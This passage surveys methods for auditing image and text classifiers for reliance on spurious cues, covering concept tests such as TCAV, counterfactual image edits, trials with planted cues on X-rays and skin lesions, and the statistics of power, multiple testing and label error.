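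In the main experiment, the classifier read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Ten cues were associated with the labels. The edits showed that a classifier built on the language model BERT used nine of them and one built on RoBERTa used six, with the same result in three training runs. Neither classifier used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. Three other cues for contradiction affected only the BERT classifier. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so testing that data could not have revealed this difference.

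For classifiers of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 cues tested, all of which were words or phrases associated with positive or negative reviews. *UNMASK* treats this as the correct result, since such words express the sentiment the classifiers are supposed to detect. But the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so they may often have replaced one positive word with another. The result is therefore evidence that the classifiers didn't depend on those specific words, but not that they ignored positive words in general.

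In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label. If 6% of rewrites change the correct label, even a perfect classifier could lower its average probability for the original label by up to 6 percentage points, twice the threshold. A small effect could therefore come entirely from faulty edits. When a text contained several cues, the rewrites also removed them all at once, so the measured effect can exceed what any single cue contributes. On a dataset of toxic comments, removing cues together confirmed all ten cues for BERT, while a stricter test that removed only one at a time confirmed nine.

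### What "only the colour changed" can mean

An auditor needs to specify what a colour edit should leave unchanged, and for some colours there is more than one reasonable choice. A fire department that repainted its red engines lime-yellow would probably also replace the white lettering, which is hard to read on yellow. The auditor could test three different questions about the classifier by changing only the paint, changing the paint and the lettering, or using photographs of engines that were yellow from the start, whose equipment may also differ.

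Colour is harder to isolate when whatever causes it also changes other features. A tomato turns red as it ripens, and ripening also changes the texture of its skin. Changing only the colour of a green tomato produces a red but otherwise unripe tomato, which may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. Making the tomato riper produces a more realistic picture, but then a change in the prediction can't be attributed to colour alone.

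Bjøru and colleagues distinguish a concept's direct effect from its total effect, which also includes effects through other features the concept changes. In one woman's photograph, making her old while leaving her hair colour and glasses unchanged did not change the classifier's label from "young" to "old". When her hair and glasses could also change with age, the label had a 0.121 probability of changing. The direct effect depends on which other concepts the auditor lists. If the list included every visible sign of age, age would have no direct effect. The total effect doesn't have this problem, but calculating it requires a causal model.

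Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels, however many there are, almost never determine what an image would have looked like if one feature had been different. This is true even if we know which features cause which. For example, suppose we edit a photograph of a woman to make her look older. Her sex should stay the same, but an editing model trained on photographs of older men and younger women may change it. Her hair should perhaps turn grey, but no one can tell from the data whether this woman's hair would. Pan and Bareinboim therefore propose a method that preserves the features the user cares about, so someone has to specify those features.

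An auditor who recolours the image directly avoids this problem by choosing exactly which pixels to change, and can try more than one version. Suppose that, after subtracting the effect of a red-to-red edit, changing only the paint has an effect of 2 points and changing both the paint and the lettering has an effect of 7. The auditor could then report that the classifier relies on the fire engine's livery, but that the paint colour alone accounts for only a small part of the effect.

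## Trials of the tests on classifiers with a known cue

When an audit flags red in an ordinary classifier, there is no known answer to check the result against, so researchers try the tests on classifiers whose cue they know, usually because they planted it. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a network and confirm that it relies on the artefact. A working test should flag this network, the positive control, but not a negative control that ignores the artefact. Kim and colleagues' caption experiment with TCAV and the inserted lenses used to check ICON were trials of this kind. Other trials have compared several methods at once or examined what happens when the auditor doesn't know which cue to test.

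### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue accompanied a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, networks sorted children into five stages of bone development, and the tag accompanied the pre-puberty stage.

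To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class. They added the cue and calculated the spurious score, which is the share of these images that the network then moved into that class. This is again the probability of sufficiency, here for adding a tag. They counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1 in every class.

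If the cue were red paint, model B would score 1 and model A would score 0. But a low score doesn't rule out reliance. The earlier model that outputs "fire engine" only for vehicles with both red paint and a ladder relies on red paint, yet it would count as normal. The thresholds also exclude networks with scores between 0.1 and 0.85, so the trial can't measure how well a test detects moderate reliance.

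Adebayo and colleagues then compared the explanations that each method produced:

| Measure | What they compared | Result for a good method |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | A reliant network's explanation of images with the cue, and an ideal explanation that points only to the cue | Similar |
| Unknown cue | A reliant and a normal network's explanations of images without the cue | Different |
| False alarm | A reliant and a normal network's explanations of images with the cue | Different |

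In the TCAV tests on hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were regions that radiologists examine, such as the wrist. When the researchers added the planted cue as a concept, TCAV could reveal reliance on the tag and the stripe, but not on the blur. When they left the cue out, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between reliant and normal networks for any of the three cues. An auditor would have even less evidence, because they would seldom have a normal version of the same network for comparison. Similarly, an audit of a fire engine classifier that tests only ladders and lettering may not reveal that the classifier relies on red.

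Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that TCAV raises few false alarms, but their evidence is hard to interpret. In their results table, reliant and normal networks do not differ significantly on the false alarm measure, which by their definition would be a bad sign.

False alarms were clearer for heat maps, whose similarity the researchers scored on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the reliant networks' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal networks ignored the tag, but their maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. For the blur, even the reliant networks' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

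Software can propose concepts when the auditor doesn't suspect a particular cue. One method cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and runs TCAV on the groups. The researchers checked only the cutting step, which isolated the tag in 25% of the images they tried and did not work for the stripe or the blur. Isolating the tag in a quarter of the images might be enough for an auditor to notice it, since the method pools segments from many images. Red paint would be harder to find this way, because a segment that contains the paint also contains part of the vehicle's shape.

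### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to judge networks that classify dog breeds. They told a randomly chosen group that the network might rely on a proxy cue and gave the others no warning. Participants received heat maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or, in a control group, only the network's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

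| Information received | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that had both the warning and the TCAV scores gave a reliant network a median rating below the midpoint. A warning without an explanation didn't help, since people who had only the predictions gave the reliant network a 4.

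The TCAV result is less impressive than it first appears, because the warning lowered the median ratings of both networks by one point and so left the reliant network one point below the normal one. That turned a neutral verdict on the reliant network into a rejection, but it also made participants less willing to recommend the normal network, which had nothing wrong with it. The table shows no change in participants' ability to distinguish the networks, although medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real one.

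### Information that people may not notice

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), reports a partly contrary result from a test that used a second machine learning model as the judge instead of a human. The team trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. The judge learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to decide whether explanations from the remaining 60 networks came from one that relied on the cue. The explainer divergence score is the judge's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

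The networks classified shapes in two sets of generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise spread over the whole picture. The ranges below cover all three:

| Explanation | Judge's accuracy, dSprites | Judge's accuracy, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

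The judge did better than chance even with pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes. For 3dshapes, it could identify a reliant network from such a picture's heat map at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heat maps that would alert a person.

This is consistent with the finding that auditors miss cues they haven't named, because the judge had learned from explanations of 70 networks that relied on the cue, each labelled with the correct answer, and no auditor has that advantage. The experiment tests whether explanations contain any trace of reliance, while Adebayo and colleagues test whether someone would notice it. An auditor with a single fire engine classifier can't learn what the trace looks like. The judge might also have learned some other difference between the two groups of networks, which were trained on different images.

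We also can't infer much about TCAV from the low scores for concepts. The method that Cardozo and colleagues tested uses the network's activations to measure which concepts it encodes, not how the class score responds to them. Encoding still gave some indication of reliance here, probably because a network can learn to discard a cue it doesn't need.

### A generator with seven settings for skin lesions

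Stripes and tags have little in common with the features that doctors look for. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a trial that used the seven concepts in a melanoma checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). They tested whether an audit with generated images could identify the concept that a classifier had learned to detect, and whether TCAV could do the same.

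Their generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. It took seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept. To test whether a classifier relied on pigmentation, the researchers generated a lesion with pigmentation set to 0, raised it to 1 while keeping the starting noise and the other six numbers the same, and measured the change in the class score. They repeated this from four sets of starting values. Two came from real harmless lesions and melanomas, and the other two were artificial extremes.

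The first problem was the colour cast mentioned earlier, which put about four fifths of the images outside the normal colour range. Rahman and colleagues traced it to the starting noise, whose average colour largely determined that of the finished image. They replaced the noise's average colour with one calculated to give a colour typical of real images, and the share of outliers fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The audit would have been hard to trust without this correction, because changing only the target colour moved the melanoma classifiers' class scores by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

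The settings also changed concepts other than their own, as measured by a second concept model trained on expert labels. Four settings (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression) raised their own concept more than any other setting did, and the researchers used these for their main tests. But a setting could meet this standard and still raise another concept more than its own. The pigmentation setting raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil by 7.2, so either change could explain a rise in a class score.

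### A control that had learned the wrong concept

Before the first audit, Rahman and colleagues wrote down a rule for deciding whether the audit worked. They trained one positive-control classifier to distinguish the quarter of images with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest, and another to do the same for pigmentation. For each, the intended concept had to have the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of the four sets of starting values. A negative-control classifier, trained on shuffled melanoma labels, had to respond much less than the melanoma classifiers did.

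The pigmentation control passed for all four sets of starting values, but the veil control failed for all four, so the audit was not valid by its own rule.

The control was at least partly at fault. Its labels came from a concept model that gave almost every image a veil value close to zero, and just 41 of 33,126 images reached 0.5. The quarters of images with the highest and lowest veil values therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. A classifier trained to separate these groups would probably learn to use blood vessels and pigment. The audit results were consistent with this. The vascular and pigmentation settings each raised the control's class score by 4.9, while the veil setting raised it by 1.2.

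TCAV identified the veil in this control. This result doesn't support TCAV, because the researchers had chosen its concept images with the same labels. The concept images had the same imbalance as the control, so the CAV for "veil" could also have represented blood vessels.

### Sixteen matched controls

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls by matching images. For each image with a high value for the target concept, they found one with a low value that was similar in the other six concepts and had the same melanoma label. The two groups now differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by no more than 0.158 in any other concept. The researchers trained four controls for each of four concepts, three with the ResNet-50 design and one with ViT-B/16, a different type of network.

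The audit identified the intended concept in all 16. TCAV identified it in 11, counting a concept as identified only if its score was both the highest and significant in at least six of eight combinations of layer, concept images and test images. Captum's version of TCAV, run with its default settings, failed on all three matched controls the researchers gave it.

Matching the training groups changed the result because it changed what the control classifiers learned. If the groups differ in blood vessels as well as the veil, a classifier may learn to use blood vessels, and an audit that reports them would be correct but marked wrong. When the groups differ in little except the target cue, the classifier is much more likely to rely on that cue.

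But a second change limited the matched controls to the four concepts with the better settings, and so left out the veil. Nobody showed that the audit could recognise a classifier that does use the veil, and it might well have failed, since the veil setting was one of the three that did not control their own concept well.

Four of TCAV's five failures on the matched controls were on the ViT-B/16 networks, and it passed 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls. Rahman and colleagues partly attribute TCAV's weak results to the last layer of ResNet-50, where every score has to be 0 or 1 for the reason Aslam and colleagues proved, but this can't explain the ViT-B/16 failures. The comparison therefore reflects the type of network as much as the method.

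A simpler method, regression, did as well as the generated images. The researchers used it to predict each control's class score from concepts and colour measured in real photographs, and the target had the largest coefficient in all 16 controls. But correlation between concepts misleads a regression, and matching had removed most of that correlation. The controls were therefore easier for this method than ordinary melanoma classifiers are. Similarly, an auditor who tests colour methods only on fire engines matched for ladders would not learn how the methods behave when red and ladders go together.

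### Why the success covers three concepts

The same concept model had supplied the labels for both the generator and the matched controls. If it mistook dark hair for pigment network, for example, the generator would draw dark hair, the control would detect it, and the audit would pass despite the error.

Rahman and colleagues therefore repeated the trial with labels from the second concept model, after fixing a new rule. All 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed. Regression had only 37 matched pairs, and the rule required 50, so they count the audit as valid only for the other three concepts.

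The result of 12 out of 12 amounts to only three separate tests, because the four controls for each concept share the same image pairs and differ only in their random starting weights or design. The two concept models also learned from the same expert-labelled dataset and could share its errors. On photographs from another centre, the second model could barely distinguish typical from atypical pigment network, with an AUC of 0.58. The audit may therefore be reliably detecting something that the two models treat as pigment network but a dermatologist would not.

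### Eighteen classifiers with nothing to find

The negative control failed once each classifier's response was divided by the spread of its scores on real photographs. Its largest response was then 47% of the typical response of the melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit the researchers had set. Without this adjustment, the figure was only 2%, because the control's class scores hardly varied from image to image.

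They trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, for a total of 18. None could have learned anything about melanoma from these labels. The significance test still showed a positive effect in 13% of the combinations of classifier, concept and starting values that they checked. Under the rule for positive controls, 4 of the 18 would have qualified as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment network detector.

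The test treats each generated series of images as an independent observation, so it establishes only that one network responds consistently. A network trained on shuffled labels can also respond consistently, since any function of the pixels will tend to respond to a large change in the picture. TCAV's t-test has a similar problem, because more refits can make a negligible effect statistically significant.

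A better measure was the target's effect minus the largest effect of any other concept, divided by the spread of the classifier's scores. It separated 23 of the 24 matched controls for the three validated concepts from every classifier with shuffled labels. The regression controls had values near zero, which is another reason not to rely on their earlier passes. Rahman and colleagues devised this measure after they had the results, so it still needs a new trial.

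Raising the pigmentation setting raised the melanoma score in all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. The average response was about four times that of the classifiers with shuffled labels. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to whatever the setting changes, but it is less clear how much of the response is to pigmentation itself. In a follow-up analysis of six classifiers, the measured change in pigmentation accounted for 0.38 to 1.38 of the rise in the class score, and the change in overall colour accounted for 0.38 to 1.40.

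Side effects can hide reliance as well as exaggerate it. Raising the vascular setting had almost no effect on most of the melanoma classifiers. The follow-up analysis suggested that they did respond to blood vessels, but that raising the setting also reduced other concepts, which cancelled part of the response. This explanation is tentative because the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the classifiers' responses.

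### Searching for cues without naming them

In every melanoma test, the auditor had a list of seven concepts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which needs no such list. SpRAy computes a heat map for every image and groups images with similar maps. If a network recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag, the two kinds of image should form separate groups, which a person can inspect.

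They used the five tasks that Bender and colleagues had used to test counterexamples, and built small, strongly biased datasets for four of them. In the version described here, cue and class agreed in 980 of 1,000 images, with 10 exceptions in each class. The networks learned the cues thoroughly. For the tissue slides, accuracy was 99% on validation images with the same bias but only 55% on test images in which hospital and disease were unrelated.

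SpRAy had to find the rare images in which cue and class disagree. The table gives the share of the images it assigned to each rare group that belonged there:

| Task | Proxy cue | Rare group in one class | Rare group in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 100% | 82% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 20% | 58% |
| Blond hair | Sex | No usable groups | No usable groups |
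| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | No usable groups | 73% |
| Growth stage of egg follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% | 63% |

The method worked well only for the simplest cue, and these figures probably overstate its performance. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so after trying many layers and settings, Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on plots. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

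Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been correct detections of cues other than the planted one. In the tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and, by an accident of sampling, appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the photographs of hair, it often grouped people by background colour. The networks may have relied on both cues, but Delzer and Bender couldn't check because the images weren't labelled for them. A trial that counts only the planted cue as correct will penalise a method for finding other cues that the network uses.

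*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) starts from the classifier's mistakes. It breaks a network's activations into candidate concepts and works out how each would have to change to correct an error. Suppose a classifier misses a lime-yellow fire engine and labels a red van "fire engine". If it relies on red, adding red would help correct the first mistake and removing red would help correct the second. The method flags concepts that follow this pattern. It recovered the known cues in coloured digits and in photographs of birds on land and water. On photographs of celebrities, the flagged concepts only partly matched the labelled cue, sex. Suppressing them still raised accuracy in the worst group by up to 10.4 percentage points, so sex may not have been the only cue causing errors. The method needs examples of the mistakes, which an audit set with no lime-yellow fire engines and no red vans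 won't contain.

An AI agent can also propose a cue, run experiments on it and revise the proposal if the results contradict it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reports that such an agent found previously unreported dependencies in existing image networks. Finding unknown cues is closer to an auditor's real problem than detecting a planted tag, but auditors have no complete list of the cues an existing network uses, so they cannot count the ones the agent missed.

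### Choosing a method with two photographs

Delzer and Bender also compared ways to correct the networks. Two of them use a CAV for the proxy cue, so their success depends partly on whether the CAV represents the cue. One of these removes the CAV's direction from the activations. With correct cue labels, this raised accuracy averaged over the four groups from 51.1% to 78.6% for the squares, but only from 72.7% to 74.4% for blond hair. A small gain may mean either that the CAV missed the cue or that the network learned little else it could use.

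The other method retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV. It usually did better than removing the direction, with 81.3% against 72.1% on the tissue slides, but small changes in its settings could change its results drastically. Retraining on counterexamples did best on six of the nine datasets. Bender helped to develop that method, and it used a teacher network trained on unbiased data, so an independent comparison would be useful.

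The difficulty most relevant to an audit was choosing the settings. Apart from the follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so a network's validation accuracy on the group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a corrected network classifies about 40% of a rare group correctly, it has a 16% chance of getting both images right. With 20 such networks and independent results, the probability that at least one gets both right is 97%.

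In one version of the blond hair task, validation accuracy was highest when the researchers removed the CAV's direction at the first layer they could choose after the input, but accuracy on the much larger test set was highest when they removed it at the sixth. An auditor who tries several layers and reports the one that best separates a handful of lime-yellow fire engines likewise risks choosing a layer that would not be the best on a larger sample.

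### How natural cues differ from planted ones

TCAV's success with the hospital tag is weak evidence that it would detect reliance on a natural colour cue such as red paint. Like the captions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the tag is easier to isolate than red paint. The tag looks the same in every X-ray, while red paint looks different in sun and shade and tends to appear with ladders and lettering. Of the cues that Adebayo and colleagues planted, the blur is the closest to red paint, because it covers a large area and has no shape of its own, and TCAV missed it.

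Planted cues also tend to produce extreme reliance. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the degree of reliance by adding a block of solid colour, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10 percentage points. It trains a classifier at each of the 11 levels and calculates how closely a method's concept scores correlate with the classifier's reliance on the block. This design is better for finding how much reliance a test needs before it responds, but the correlation alone doesn't show that. If reliance rose evenly with the share of images containing the block, a method whose scores stayed flat until that share passed 50% and then rose steadily would still have a correlation of 0.89.

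Matched controls come closer to natural cues, since pigment network is a real feature of skin, but the right answer is less certain. Rahman and colleagues point out that they know what they trained each control to detect, but not how it does so, and that it may use an accompanying feature that neither concept model measures.

Researchers have found some natural cues because someone suspected them. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons' ink marks on the skin raised a certified network's melanoma scores and reduced the share of harmless lesions it classified correctly from 84.1% to 45.8%. In another study they cite, DeGrave and colleagues generated edited images that changed the predictions of five skin classifiers and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, as well as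 pigmentation in the lesion. The dermatologists didn't have to name these cues beforehand, but they could describe only the differences they noticed, and there is no way to count the ones they missed.

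## Planning an audit and reading its result

Before running any test, an auditor has to choose which concepts to test. A cue can mislead a classifier only if it predicts the label and the network can detect it in the images. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, measure these two properties, which they call utility and detectability, without needing the classifier itself. Utility is the mutual information between the cue A and the label Y:

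utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Half of the 1,000 vehicles in the audit set are fire engines, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so red has a utility of 0.53. A cue that agreed with the class in only 63% of the photographs would have a utility of about 0.05.

To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the cue from the images, then calculate how much its predictions reveal about the cue among images with the same label. Without the restriction to the same label, a network could seem to detect red in greyscale photographs just by recognising fire engines.

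### Trials of the screening method

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this problem with photographs of skin lesions. They invented a yes-or-no cue and assigned it more often to malignant lesions, but changed nothing in the images. Networks still predicted the cue well above chance. When the researchers compared only lesions with the same diagnosis, detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

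In other experiments they applied heavy JPEG compression, mostly to malignant lesions, then tested the trained classifiers on images in which only the benign lesions were compressed. As the cue's utility rose, the classifiers' AUC on these images fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. In a trial of 36 combinations of artefact and utility, the method detected 32. The four it missed used very light compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers. Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to harm the classifiers' performance more.

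These results support using the two measures to choose what to test first. The evidence for natural cues is more limited. In the original skin images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin tone, rulers and ink markings, but they didn't test whether any classifier used these cues.

The successor method, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, gave these results for another collection of skin images:

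| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Few auditors would have thought to test image height, especially as the researchers had resized every image to the same size. Height probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the image. The utility of height is small, but the researchers estimate that a perfectly detectable cue with this utility could lower a classifier's AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case. Skin tone ranked second in the earlier collection but has no utility here, so an auditor should repeat the screening for each dataset.

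Drenkow and colleagues caution that an intended cue, such as a ladder, would also have high utility and detectability, so someone who knows the subject must still remove such cues from the list. They also caution that comparing images with the same label is appropriate only when the class determines what the image looks like. For example, a model might predict deaths from hospital records. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so wounds and disease will appear related even if they are unrelated among all patients.

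### What to write down first

The auditor should write a plan before looking at any results. For red, it might read:

- **Hypothesis:** the classifier recognises non-red fire engines less often than red ones.
- **Class and layer:** "fire engine", at the final output.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** a drop of 10 percentage points.
- **Test:** a two-sided comparison of the two recognition rates at the 0.05 level.
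- **Decision rule:** what to report if the result is significant, if it isn't, and if the same test fails on a positive control.

An auditor who tries five layers and three definitions of "red" without a plan can easily report only the most striking of the fifteen results.

In their audit of melanoma classifiers, Rahman and colleagues wrote each decision rule into their code before the run that tested it. For the later rules, they also printed a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if the rule's text changes. They acknowledge that a fingerprint doesn't prove when they wrote a rule, and that they didn't register the rules with an outside body.

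A rule can also be bad even if the auditor sets it in advance. Rahman and colleagues' first rule relied partly on a single classifier trained on shuffled labels. Of the 18 such classifiers they eventually trained, 11 would have passed this rule and 7 would have failed, so the verdict depended heavily on which one they happened to train first.

The plan should also state how much reliance is tolerable. With enough photographs, a drop of half a percentage point becomes statistically significant, even if it is too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore replaces the null hypothesis of no difference with the hypothesis that the difference is no larger than a stated tolerance. The paper compares groups of people, but the method also works for comparing red and non-red vehicles.

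Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the auditor calculates a 95% lower bound on the drop. A lower bound of 7 is evidence that the drop exceeds the tolerance. A lower bound of 2 is evidence of a drop, but not of one larger than 5 points. If the bound is 0, the auditor hasn't established any drop.

### Fifty non-red fire engines are too few

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of red fire engines and 80% of non-red ones. With 450 red engines and 50 non-red ones, the standard error of the difference is

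√(0.9 × 0.1 / 450 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.058

or 5.8 percentage points. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the observed drop must be at least 1.96 times this, or about 11.4 points. The true drop is 10 points, so the auditor will get a significant result only about 40% of the time. As before, the number of non-red engines matters most:

| Red fire engines | Non-red fire engines | Power |
|---|---|---|
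| 450 | 50 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 42% |
| 450 | 100 | 65% |
| 450 | 150 | 80% |

With only 50 non-red engines, the test reaches 80% power only if the true drop is about 18 points or more. Low power also makes significant results overstate smaller drops. If the true drop is 10 points, an observed drop of 10 points isn't significant in this design, so every significant result will be an overestimate.

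Editing can reduce the number of photographs needed. If recolouring makes the classifier miss 10% of the vehicles and never has the opposite effect, the paired recolouring test has about 94% power with 100 vehicles.

Holding a correlated concept fixed reduces the test's power further, as in the earlier livery example. Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* that, in a simple linear model with two variables, the importance that remains for one after accounting for the other is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. If red and "fire brigade livery" have a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of red's importance remains, and the auditor would need roughly ten times as many photographs for the same power.

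Some audit designs include too few comparison classifiers to produce a significant result. Rahman and colleagues compared each melanoma classifier with their 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Even if a melanoma classifier responds more strongly than all 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so they treat these comparisons as descriptive. With one more classifier trained on shuffled labels, a p-value of 0.05 would have been possible.

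### A thousand tests

An audit of 20 concepts, 10 classes and 5 layers involves 1,000 tests. If every null hypothesis is true, an auditor who uses a threshold of 0.05 should expect 50 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.00005, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k results.

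Suppose 50 of the 1,000 null hypotheses are false, the tests are independent, and each real effect averages four standard errors. The auditor can then expect roughly these results:

| Rule | Real effects flagged, out of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49 | 48 |
| Bonferroni | 24 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 41 | 2 |

Without a correction, about half of the flags are wrong. Bonferroni removes nearly all the false alarms but misses half of the real effects.

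Which error rate to control depends on what will happen to the flagged concepts. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, control the false discovery rate when flagging groups that a model may treat badly, but use stricter bounds that hold for all groups at once when certifying that a model performs adequately. They reason that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. In an audit of a tool that predicts reoffending, they tested 58 groups for false positive rates more than 5 points above average and allowed 10% of the flags to be wrong. An auditor could similarly use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose concepts for follow-up with edited images. Tang and colleagues use "certify" differently, to mean establishing that a model has exceeded the tolerance.

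The false discovery rate describes the whole list of flags, not any one of them. If 40 of the flags are obvious, such as "wheels" for buses, the two false alarms may be among the few interesting ones. Adding obvious concepts to an audit also makes it easier for a doubtful one to be flagged, because the threshold rises with the number of flags. The standard procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, while Bonferroni works however they are related.

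Corrections for multiple testing are easy to neglect. Li recommends a Bonferroni correction for TCAV but omits it from a worked example with three concepts because the example uses only a few random datasets. The example still needs the correction, even though having few datasets reduces the power of the tests.

Another way to limit false alarms is to repeat the test on new data, as *UNMASK* does with two separate parts of its data. The simplest way is to run fewer tests. An auditor who suspects that a fire engine classifier relies on red can also make the test for red the main result and present the other 999 as exploratory.

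### When finding no effect is informative

Suppose the classifier recognises 405 of the 450 red fire engines (90%) and 43 of the 50 non-red ones (86%). The 4-point difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 14 points. The auditor can't rule out reliance on colour, because the data are compatible both with no reliance and with a drop larger than the 10 points the auditor wanted to detect.

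To clear the classifier, the auditor can instead take as the null hypothesis that the drop is at least 5 points. Rejecting this hypothesis requires a 95% upper bound below 5 points, but here the bound is about 12. If the classifier recognises 90% of red and non-red engines alike, the auditor would need about 440 non-red engines for an 80% chance of clearing it. The auditor must set the 5-point margin in the plan, because an auditor who chose it after seeing the result could always pick a number just above the upper bound.

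That test covers only a drop. If a rise would matter too, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which requires convincing evidence that the difference is between −5 and 5. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a test with the opposite purpose, which flags groups whose difference lies outside such a range.

Edits give an even simpler bound. Suppose an auditor recolours 200 fire engines and no prediction changes. If the true flip rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1.5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1.5%. With three flips, the bound would be about 3.8%.

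The bound covers only that kind of edit and that kind of image. If the auditor turned red engines lime-yellow in daylight photographs, the bound doesn't cover white engines or photographs taken at night. It also assumes 200 independent vehicles. If the photographs show 20 vehicles from ten angles each, and the predictions for each vehicle tend to flip together, the bound is closer to 14%. The class score may also have changed even if no predictions flipped.

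### Errors in the colour labels

Suppose a labeller gets the colour wrong for 5% of the fire engines at random. About 22 of the 450 red engines then join the non-red group and make up roughly a third of it. If the classifier recognises 90% of red engines and 80% of non-red ones, the measured gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.7. A 5% labelling error rate can therefore reduce the measured effect by a third because the non-red group is so small.

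Labelling errors that aren't random can create an apparent effect. Suppose a vision-language model supplies the labels and tends to label anything that is plainly a fire engine "red". Of 50 lime-yellow engines, it mislabels the 25 that are easiest to recognise and correctly labels the other 25, which are distant or half hidden. Suppose also that the classifier ignores colour and recognises 90% of the engines of each colour. It recognises all of the first 25 lime-yellow engines but only 20 of the second 25, so its recognition rate is 80% for the engines labelled non-red and about 91% for those labelled red. The auditor would find an 11-point gap even though the classifier ignores colour.

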